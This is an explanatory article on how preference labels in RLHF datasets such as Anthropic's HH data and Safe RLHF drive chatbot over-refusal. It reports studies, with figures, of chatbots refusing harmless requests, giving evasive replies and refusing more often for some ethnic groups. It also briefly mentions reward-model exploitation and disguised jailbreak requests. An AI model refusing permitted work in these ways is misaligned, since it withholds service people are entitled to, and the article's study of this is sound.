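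The harmless-only models also did badly on ordinary requests. On two sets of questions where one answer was clearly better, they preferred that answer only 16 to 18 per cent of the time. However, they beat the helpful-only models on tests designed to catch superficially impressive answers, scoring 64 to 74 per cent against 21 to 41 per cent. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes models harder to fool. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to favour the less impressive reply rather than the less harmful one, which would lower their scores on most tests but raise them on tests where the more impressive reply is worse.

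Training on mixed labels helped overall, but the resulting models didn't fully combine the two standards. The mixed models correctly preferred a refusal for 87 per cent of offensive requests but only 42 per cent of dangerous ones, compared with 96 per cent for the harmless-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to a small set of neurons, the units that make up the network. About half of the neurons most active on one kind of data were also among the most active on the other. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy on harmlessness tests by 10 points, while switching off those linked only to harmlessness cut it by about 1. All of these models were small, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the conflict would be weaker in larger ones.

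### One score for two standards

When helpful and harmless labels go into the same dataset, the reward model usually gets no information about whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but isn't part of the model's input. The rater's identity is another example.

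They proved that a single score then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from all possible replies, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score. Under those conditions, the highest-scoring reply is the one that wins most often against the others, averaged across the hidden contexts.

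Suppose that helpfulness raters rank the cinema replies, from best to worst, as detailed tip, vague tip, explained refusal, non-answer, while harmlessness raters rank them explained refusal, non-answer, vague tip, detailed tip. The table gives the average number of other replies that each reply beats.

| Reply | Helpfulness labels only | Harmlessness labels only | Half of each | Three quarters helpfulness |
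|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed tip | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Vague tip | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Explained refusal | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Non-answer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal numbers of labels, the explained refusal ranks first because it does reasonably well by both standards. The detailed tip overtakes it once more than 60 per cent of the labels are about helpfulness. The top-ranked reply therefore depends on how many labels of each kind the developer collected, though the developer may not have intended that mix as a decision about safety.

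Without the explained refusal, the three remaining replies are all bad. If equal numbers of labels are about helpfulness and harmlessness, each reply gets exactly one win on average, so all three get the same score. If slightly more labels are about helpfulness, the detailed tip comes first, and if slightly more are about harmlessness, the non-answer does. An acceptable candidate gives the two groups of raters something close to a compromise, but when every candidate is bad, the top reply depends on which kind of label is more common.

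Borda count also ignores how much worse one reply is than another. If the question were about explosives instead of cinema tickets, the detailed reply could still beat the same number of rivals and get the same score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each reply from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. Averaging the values directly would let a very large harm outweigh a modest gain in usefulness.

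The context in the HH data is only partly hidden, because the prompt often reveals it. People on the helpfulness task rarely asked for help with crimes, so a reward model that recognizes a criminal request can rely mostly on the harmlessness labels. This is probably why larger models performed better on mixed data. The prompt no longer reveals the context when someone disguises a harmful request as an ordinary task, a common form of "jailbreak". Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

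They trained reward models on the HH data and gave them pairs of replies to such prompts, one safe and one harmful.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the combined labels judged helpfulness almost as well as the helpful-only model but preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of cases. The harmless-only model did no better than chance on helpfulness, whereas Anthropic's had done far worse than chance. The two teams used different models and training methods, which may affect how strong the conflict is.

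Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. When helpful and harmless labels disagree about a reply, the range should be wide. The text of the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for a model trained on helpful labels and 77 per cent for one trained on harmless labels, but only 53 per cent for one trained on both. The method detected the conflict even though the training data did not identify which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness.

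They then judged each reply by the bottom end of its range. For one version of the method, this cut the share of harmful replies preferred from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, while agreement with the helpfulness labels stayed at 66.2 per cent. This cautious score should count against the detailed cinema tip, which one group of raters likes and the other rejects. It protects much less when both groups rank two bad replies the same way, because the range can then be narrow and the model still has no fixed point below which a reply is unacceptable.

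## Do these labels make chatbots evasive?

Harmlessness labels can make a chatbot evasive. When researchers added the harmless part of the HH dataset to the training data of three small models, refusals of harmless prompts rose from almost zero to between 16 and 34 per cent. It is much less clear how much of that effect comes from pairs in which both replies are bad, because no experiment described here isolates them. Evasiveness also has other causes. Anthropic's current models rarely refuse harmless requests, even though the company still collects human preferences.

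### Anthropic's early chatbots

Early in their 2022 project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their chatbots gave the same exaggerated replies to any even slightly sensitive question, which made the chatbots much less useful. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers compared the reward model's scores for one chatbot's replies with its scores for the replies in the labelled data. The chatbot scored near the top of the data's range on red-teaming prompts, but its scores on ordinary requests were typical of the data and had room to improve. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. They expected such a chatbot to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

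Their explanation is that harmlessness was easier to learn. To score well on a red-teaming prompt, a chatbot probably only has to recognize the request as harmful and reply "I can't answer that," whereas a helpful reply has to be different for every request.

Another of their experiments suggests that red-teaming prompts are indeed easy to recognize. They built a detector from the internal activity of their largest language model and gave it only ten examples of harmful prompts. Shown one red-teaming prompt and one ordinary request, it would score the red-teaming prompt as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time.

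But the two kinds of prompt differ in subject as well as intent. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpful part covered subjects like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A chatbot could therefore learn to be cautious about whole subjects instead of harmful aims. That would explain why a slightly sad or awkward question got the same treatment as a dangerous one.

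Very high scores are also less reliable. Bai and colleagues split their labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot with one reward model and scored its replies with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Some of the apparent improvement after that point came from exploiting that reward model's errors. The experiment used helpful and harmless labels together, so it doesn't show that overrating evasive replies was one of those errors.

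### The "hostage negotiator" and the partial fix

Collecting more harmlessness labels of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. If a flat refusal already counts as the least harmful reply, a chatbot that gives one has nothing more to learn from those labels. Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that could act as a "hostage negotiator" and talk users out of harmful plans.

The chatbot could learn little from the labels about how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, because red-teamers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues say their models never learned what such a reply might look like beyond the first turn.

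The researchers partly solved the problem of exaggerated replies by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the last phase of training. A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that a partly trained chatbot treats all questions about painkillers alike. Compared with answering, a refusal gains *a* points on a harmful question and loses *b* points on an innocent one. If a share *s* of the questions is harmful, refusing all of them pays off when

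s × a > (1 − s) × b

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, refusing scores higher than answering when more than a quarter of the questions are harmful. If 40 of the 100 painkiller questions in the training prompts are harmful ones written by red-teamers, the chatbot learns to refuse all 100. Adding 100 innocent painkiller questions cuts the harmful share to 20 per cent, so answering scores higher.

This fix requires no new labels, so the developer's choice of training prompts partly determines how evasive a chatbot becomes, even if raters' choices stay the same. A chatbot that could tell the two kinds of painkiller question apart wouldn't face this trade-off.

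The final chatbot was still sometimes evasive. When the researchers asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion, then explained that same-sex marriage was legal throughout the United States and that most Americans supported it. But it gave a full answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. Bai and colleagues say that adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness let them produce either chatbots that avoided sensitive subjects or ones that almost always engaged with them.

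Harmlessness training seems to have done little to worsen replies to ordinary requests. The researchers hired professional writers to produce examples of good conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the replies of a chatbot trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers' replies 56 per cent of the time. For a chatbot trained only on helpfulness, the figure was 51 per cent. Many of the writers' prompts were easy, so harmlessness training could still have worsened replies to harder ones.

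### Did raters reward evasiveness?

Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* gave a more direct diagnosis. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The introduction attributes this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

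A later section says, more cautiously, that the instructions "likely" produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness, which likely led the reward models to favour evasive replies. A footnote adds that asking workers to pick the more harmful reply may also have contributed, as Bai and colleagues had argued. Anthropic had no experiment that separated the two explanations.

The claim that workers rewarded evasiveness is also ambiguous. They may have preferred "I can't answer that" to a harmful reply, which is sensible when nothing better is available, or to an explained refusal, which would be a real preference for evasiveness. The first was probably far more common, because the models that wrote the replies seldom produced good refusals. If so, the chatbot could have learned to be evasive from pairs of bad replies even if every worker chose sensibly.

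The chatbot may have kept refusing for a related reason. Refusals are much more common in red-teaming conversations than in ordinary ones, so an earlier refusal is a sign that the user is hostile. A chatbot that learned to rely on this sign would keep refusing even after the user moved on to a harmless request. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but it fits the behaviour.

There is some evidence that the chatbot became more evasive as training went on. Anthropic had a new group of workers compare versions of it from different stages and told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. The chatbot's harmlessness ratings fell in the later stages, even though an automatic measure based on 64 red-teaming prompts showed its replies getting steadily less harmful. Growing evasiveness would explain both results, and Anthropic suspects that it was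 the cause.

Chatbots can learn to give exaggerated replies even without harmlessness labels from people. When Anthropic replaced those labels with ones from an AI model that followed written principles, the new chatbots were almost never evasive. But with too much training, they became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies to red-teaming prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one firmly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The earlier chatbots similarly gave therapy advice to anyone with a complaint, and in both cases the chatbots overused a phrase that scored well.

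### The HH audit's training experiments

Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect of the HH labels more directly. They started with three older models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) that had not had extensive safety training, so any refusals the models learned would come mostly from the HH data.

The researchers trained each model on three versions of the dataset: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a "filtered" version that left out every conversation whose prompt mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen replies, then used DPO to train it on pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

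They tested the models on XSTest's dangerous and merely dangerous-sounding prompts, and each model answered every prompt 25 times.

| Model | Training data | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
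| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

When trained only on the helpful data, the three models almost never refused anything, however dangerous. When trained on the full dataset, they refused about half of the harmful prompts and a quarter of the harmless ones. All three changed in the same way, which is good evidence that the harmlessness data causes over-refusal in models like these.

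Many of the replies counted as refusals may have been non-answers. Chehbouni and colleagues counted any reply that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I am a computer program", and the models had begun to produce replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking." The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of replies from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1 per cent after helpful-only training. The researchers think this probably comes from the many chosen replies in which the assistant fails to understand or asks for more information.

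That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the comparisons themselves caused the evasiveness. Before DPO, the models had already learned to imitate the chosen replies, and nearly half of those in the harmless part were unhelpful. A model could have learned to say "I'm so sorry I don't understand" from imitation alone, whatever the rejected reply was. Researchers could test the role of both-bad pairs by training on a version of the dataset with only those pairs removed. Another test would be to train without the imitation step.

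The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's largest model in 2022. Since larger reward models handled mixed helpful and harmless labels better, a larger chatbot trained on the same data would probably refuse fewer harmless prompts. The audit shows that these labels can cause over-refusal, but its percentages don't apply to modern systems.

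### Some groups got many more refusals

The refusals also depended on which group the prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues took XSTest's 50 prompts related to discrimination and swapped each of the 50 identity terms into each one, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 per cent of the harmless prompts about African Americans and 88 per cent of those about Hispanic people, but 20 per cent of those about "older" people and 30 per cent of those about "young" people.

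The wording was otherwise the same, so the identity terms must have caused the difference. Their distribution in the training data probably explains why. "Young", for instance, appears more often in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where red-teamers were trying to provoke abuse. The model seems to have learned to treat the mere mention of some groups as a warning sign.

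Removing the prompts with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost all the groups tested. On XSTest as a whole, this filter mostly made the models less likely to refuse any prompt, harmful or harmless. GPT-2's refusal rate fell by about 11 points on harmless prompts and 12 points on harmful ones. The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, went from 27.5 to 26 points for GPT-2, from about 28 to 22 for Pythia and from about 37 to 38 for OPT. Chehbouni and colleagues used the filter to test their explanation, not to create a better dataset.

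These results also show how an evasive chatbot can do harm. A refusal to explain how to "kill" a computer program is merely annoying, but a chatbot that refuses innocent questions about some ethnic groups gives worse service to people who ask about those groups.

### Other causes of over-refusal

Fine-tuning a chatbot on written examples of good replies can also make it refuse too much, even though no rater compares two replies. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, summarize earlier work in which adding a small number of safety examples to the data for Llama models made them safer, but adding too many made them refuse safe prompts.

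The proportion of safety data matters for both kinds of training. Anthropic reduced the exaggerated replies by using more helpfulness prompts, while too many safety examples caused them in the Llama work. Over-refusal can therefore result from good examples in the wrong proportions as well as from bad labels.

How often a chatbot refuses can also change after training. Many chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that comes before the user's message. A system prompt that emphasizes safety can make a model more likely to refuse. Chang and colleagues describe a method that uses this effect. It compares a model's word choices with and without such a prompt, then reduces the excess caution.

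Changing a model's internal activity, without retraining it, can also make it evasive. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly explained how to blow up a balloon, but after an intervention meant to calibrate its refusals, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." In another example, the same kind of intervention turned a refusal to help rob a casino into a step-by-step guide.

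Preference training can also reduce over-refusal if the pairs reward good answers to harmless prompts. Lyu and Rahmani cite a project called POROver, which used answers from a stronger model to make very cautious models refuse less while staying about as safe.

Lyu and Rahmani's own model still refused often. They trained it with DPO on 465 of their rule-labelled pairs. On average over five training runs, it refused 41 per cent of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, and 85 per cent of 655 toxic prompts. Their rules ranked an unjustified refusal below a helpful answer, so the labels should have discouraged some of these refusals. But we can't tell whether the labels made the model more or less evasive without knowing how often it refused the same prompts before training.

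### How often do current chatbots over-refuse?

The best recent figures are far lower, at least for Anthropic's models on its own tests. According to Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of harmless requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 also gave a harmless reply to 98.76 per cent of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, so its low refusal rate didn't come from answering everything.

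Later that year, the rate of needless refusals rose slightly. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report for its November 2025 model, puts the rate at 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5, or only about one harmless request in 430, compared with 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Most of the needless refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

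In 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a rate for Claude Opus 5 that was among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

These rates can't be compared directly with the HH audit's 16 to 34 per cent, because the prompts were different and XSTest deliberately uses wording that sounds dangerous. Still, they show that a chatbot can refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. They also suggest that preference labels don't inevitably make chatbots evasive, since Anthropic still pays workers to choose between replies. The reports don't show how much of the improvement came from better labels, because models, instructions and training methods also changed.

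Harmlessness and helpfulness still conflict to some extent. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The model behind Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable replies to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model handled such harmful requests better when given the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service.

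A harmless request can also be blocked for a reason unrelated to the model's training. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with separate safeguards that passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

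*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 news report, says the outside testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over about 8 per cent of its tasks, most of them science questions. Another outside tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. A model that rarely refuses harmless requests in Anthropic's tests can therefore be part of a product that blocks many of them.

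Anthropic can adjust these safeguards separately from the model. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work that could also serve harmful ends, such as some virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A user whose biology question is blocked may reasonably find the chatbot evasive, but the block may have nothing to do with raters' choices between two replies.

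## Does rating helpfulness and harm separately solve the problem?

Separate ratings solve part of the problem. If annotators also mark each reply as safe or unsafe, a model can learn that both replies in a pair are harmful, which it can't learn from a ranking alone. But developers still have to decide how much harm to accept and how much helpfulness to give up for safety. A safe reply can also be useless. In one outside test, a chatbot trained on separate ratings refused about a fifth of harmless questions.

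### How a safety label fixes the zero point

Dai and colleagues built their method, Safe RLHF, on the same judgements as BeaverTails. Annotators labelled each reply safe or unsafe on its own, and ranked replies separately by helpfulness and by harm.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful replies higher scores. For each pair, its loss is

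loss = −ln σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − ln σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − ln σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

Here C is the cost, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The values s₁ and s₂ are +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the more harmful reply as the "winner". The other two are classification terms, which are small when unsafe replies have positive costs and safe replies have negative ones.

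Dai and colleagues derive the classification terms by imagining a borderline reply to each prompt, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. An unsafe reply y is more harmful than the borderline reply, so it should win a comparison on harm. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as

P(y is more harmful than the borderline reply) = σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y))

A safe reply should lose the same comparison, which happens with probability σ(−C(y)). Each safety label therefore works like an extra comparison with the borderline reply, which nobody has to write.

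On the cinema question, annotators would label both tips unsafe and rank the detailed tip as more harmful. The table compares two ways of scoring them.

| Cost of detailed tip | Cost of vague tip | Ranking loss | Classification terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 3.44 | 3.75 |

Both rows have the same ranking loss because the gap between the two costs is the same. The classification terms make the loss much higher when the costs are negative, so training pushes both costs above zero. The cost model can then score both tips as unacceptable and the detailed one as worse.

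The labels only show whether a reply counts as harmful. As with reward scores, a cost of 2 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a cost of 1.

### Helpfulness within a limit on harm

Ideally, the chatbot would give the most helpful reply with a cost of zero or less. Suppose the two models score the cinema replies as follows.

| Reply | Reward (helpfulness) | Cost (harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed tip | 3 | 2 |
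| Vague tip | 2 | 1 |
| Explained refusal | 1 | −2 |
| Non-answer | 0 | −1 |

The limit rules out both tips, however helpful they are. The explained refusal then beats the non-answer because it is more helpful.

Dai and colleagues couldn't enforce this limit on every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead:

maximize average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The researchers choose d. With d = 0, the limit is much weaker than the ideal rule. A chatbot that gave the detailed tip half the time and the explained refusal the other half would have an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 2. It would meet the limit and earn more reward than a chatbot that always refused. The average also covers all training prompts, so very safe replies to ordinary requests can offset harmful replies elsewhere. A larger d leaves less room for this. Dai and colleagues used d = 0 in their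 first round of training. In the next two they used d = 3, which required an average cost of −3 or lower.

They enforced the limit with a penalty, using a standard technique called the Lagrangian method. In simplified form, the chatbot is trained to maximize

training score = reward − λ × cost

where λ is the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF adjusts it during training:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × (average cost + d)

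In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. An average cost of 2 would therefore raise λ by about 2 per cent in one update, and an average cost of −2 would lower it by about as much. The penalty grows while the chatbot is too harmful and shrinks once it is within the limit, which shifts training back towards helpfulness.

The alternative is to fix λ in advance. With the scores above, the detailed tip ranks first if λ is below 0.5, and the explained refusal does if λ is higher. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the same for harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

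In theory, some fixed penalty weight can usually reach the same balance as an adjustable one, and testing only seven values could miss it. The main advantage of an adjustable weight is probably that developers don't have to find the right value by trial and error.

### Did separate labels work better?

Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged the two qualities separately. They agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they made a single combined judgement. If every annotator is equally likely to find the right answer, these rates imply that each was right about 81 per cent of the time on helpfulness, 79 per cent on safety and 74 per cent on the combined judgement.

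That is a useful gain, but it may not hold for other data. Ji and colleagues also separated the two rankings in BeaverTails, but annotators agreed on each about as often as they did on the combined judgement in the Safe RLHF project, though the two projects used different prompts and replies. Annotators agreed much more often on BeaverTails' absolute safety labels, so the cost model's zero point is based on better data than its rankings are.

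Dai and colleagues also report that, when they checked the labels, they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements but fewer than 80 per cent of the combined ones. Their quality control may explain part of this difference, because they accepted a batch of labels only if agreement reached 90 per cent.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Based on people's ratings, the final version would beat the original about 89 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness, so the chatbot didn't become safer simply by refusing everything. But separate labels can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the mix of prompts also changed and no rival method went through the same three rounds.

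Dai and colleagues made a fairer comparison using only the replies from the first round. They collected combined preference labels for these replies and used them to train a chatbot with ordinary RLHF. The chatbot became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with a newer dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained three small models on combined or separate labels, then measured how often each model beat its original version.

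| Starting model | Helpfulness, combined labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, combined labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better than combined labels in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 points, but combined labels had already produced most of the improvement. Both studies used Safe RLHF with separate labels and ordinary RLHF with combined ones. The results therefore support using separate labels with Safe RLHF, but don't show how much the labels contributed.

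### Why the cost model needs both rankings and labels

To test the design of the cost model, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained only to label replies safe or unsafe. Harmlessness improved far less, probably because a classifier has little basis for distinguishing between two unsafe replies. Training with the rankings rewards the chatbot for moving from the detailed cinema tip to the vague one, even though the vague one is still unsafe.

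Without the safety labels, the model can still learn which replies are less harmful, but it has no zero point for deciding when to reduce the penalty. Dai and colleagues say their method then becomes the same as using a fixed weight. So pairs of harmful replies can be useful for training, provided the model also gets a separate signal that both are harmful.

The cost model was better at recognizing unsafe replies than at ranking replies by harm. In the first round, it classified 95.6 per cent of test replies correctly but predicted only 74.5 per cent of the rankings. A version trained on data from all three rounds scored 85.8 per cent on classification and 70.4 per cent on ranking.

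### Llama 2's two reward models

At Meta, Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because they thought a single model would struggle with both. Like the cost model, the safety reward model was trained with an extra loss to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. An appendix to their paper compares results with and without that loss.

| Test | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
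|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred reply, one safe and one unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Picks the preferred reply, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Picks the preferred reply, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe replies it recognizes as unsafe | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The extra loss made the model much better at recognizing unsafe replies but barely better at predicting which of two unsafe replies annotators would choose. Even with the loss, it predicted their choice only 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50. This matches the cinema example, where the safety labels push both costs above zero but don't show which tip is worse. Inconsistent labels presumably caused some of the model's errors.

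Accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the annotator had preferred one reply.

| Reward model | Test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

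Each model did better than the other on its own kind of data, but the helpfulness model was close behind on safety. The models were only partly separate, because Meta included some safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data, and about a tenth of the safety model's data came from helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that adding these helpfulness comparisons especially improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs where both replies were safe.

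Meta used one of the two scores for each reply instead of a weighted sum of both. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

Helpfulness therefore didn't count directly on a tagged prompt. A non-answer would lose to an explained refusal only if the safety model had learned to prefer the refusal, as Meta's safety guidelines intended.

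On other prompts, the switch can produce odd results because it compares scores from two different models. Suppose nobody has tagged the cinema question. The detailed tip has a safety score of 0.10, which is below the threshold, so that becomes its final score. The non-answer has a safety score of 0.90, so its final score is its helpfulness score, which might be only 0.05. The harmful tip then scores higher than the harmless non-answer. The switch therefore creates a tradeoff between harm and uselessness that Meta didn't explicitly set.

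On Meta's safety test data, 89 per cent of replies that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of unsafe replies scored that low. Raising the threshold would catch more unsafe replies but also more safe ones.

Separate reward models didn't prevent over-refusal either. When Touvron and colleagues added more safety data, the average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but the chatbot refused more harmless requests. It still wrongly refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

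### Can the rankings make safe replies look unsafe?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model's loss has a structural flaw. When annotators compare two safe replies, the ranking term raises the cost of the less safe one. They say that with enough comparisons, its cost will rise above zero even though it is labelled "safe".

In their example, the safest reply has a cost of −0.9. They calculate that with only five replies to a prompt, another safe reply ends up with a cost of about 0.1. But they count all ten possible comparisons among the five replies as evidence against that one reply, and set them against only five safety labels. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison brings its own classification term for each reply, so the two kinds of evidence grow together. For one comparison, the part of the loss that depends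 on the other reply's cost C is

−ln σ(C + 0.9) − ln σ(−C)

This is lowest at C = −0.45, which is still on the safe side. Adding more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change that result. So the example doesn't show that rankings outweigh the safety labels, although a real model may still misjudge particular replies.

Pandit and colleagues' test results are harder to dismiss. The researchers had a Safe RLHF chatbot answer 1,000 prompts, many of them attempts to get around its safety training. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of the replies as safe, while human experts judged at least 714 safe. In one reply, the chatbot refused to help steal government data and called the method "dangerous and unethical". The cost model scored this reply as unsafe, and Pandit and colleagues suspect that the model was reacting to alarming words. That would be a serious flaw when both replies are bad,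 because explaining a refusal usually means naming the danger. The cost model might then rate a vague non-answer as safer than the best available reply.

This finding conflicts with the 86 per cent accuracy that Dai and colleagues report. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues also found that a cost of zero matched the point where people began to grade replies as safe. The different prompts may explain the conflict, since a model can be accurate on text that resembles its training data and fail elsewhere. The outside team may instead have used the cost model incorrectly. In a separate calculation, they assume that the safer reply should have the higher cost, which reverses Safe RLHF's rule.

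Pandit and colleagues propose a cost model trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They tested each change separately and had people judge the replies.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Safety labels only | Adjustable | 75.3% | 65.6% |
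| Safety labels only | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

This result seems to contradict the Safe RLHF experiment in which a plain classifier did worse. However, Pandit and colleagues also changed the training examples, using 2,500 replies that people had labelled for the purpose. Better examples may explain the improvement. The test prompts also came from the same curated collection, which favours their method. Nobody has settled whether harm rankings help once the safety labels are good enough.

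### Developers still have to draw the line

A safety label depends on someone's definition of "safe". Pandit and colleagues were stricter than Dai and colleagues in one respect, treating any information that could help with a malicious aim as unsafe, whatever the user intended. A cost model can learn either definition, but it can't determine which is better.

Labelling replies only as safe or unsafe also puts cinema tips and bomb instructions in the same category. Ji and colleagues added three levels of severity to PKU-SafeRLHF. Of the unsafe replies, 13.5 per cent were labelled minor, 72.5 per cent moderate and 14 per cent severe. The researchers used these levels to train a filter, which identified the severity correctly 85 per cent of the time. A developer could use the same labels to set stricter limits for severe harm, but annotators would then have to agree on how severe the harm is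 as well as on whether a reply is unsafe.

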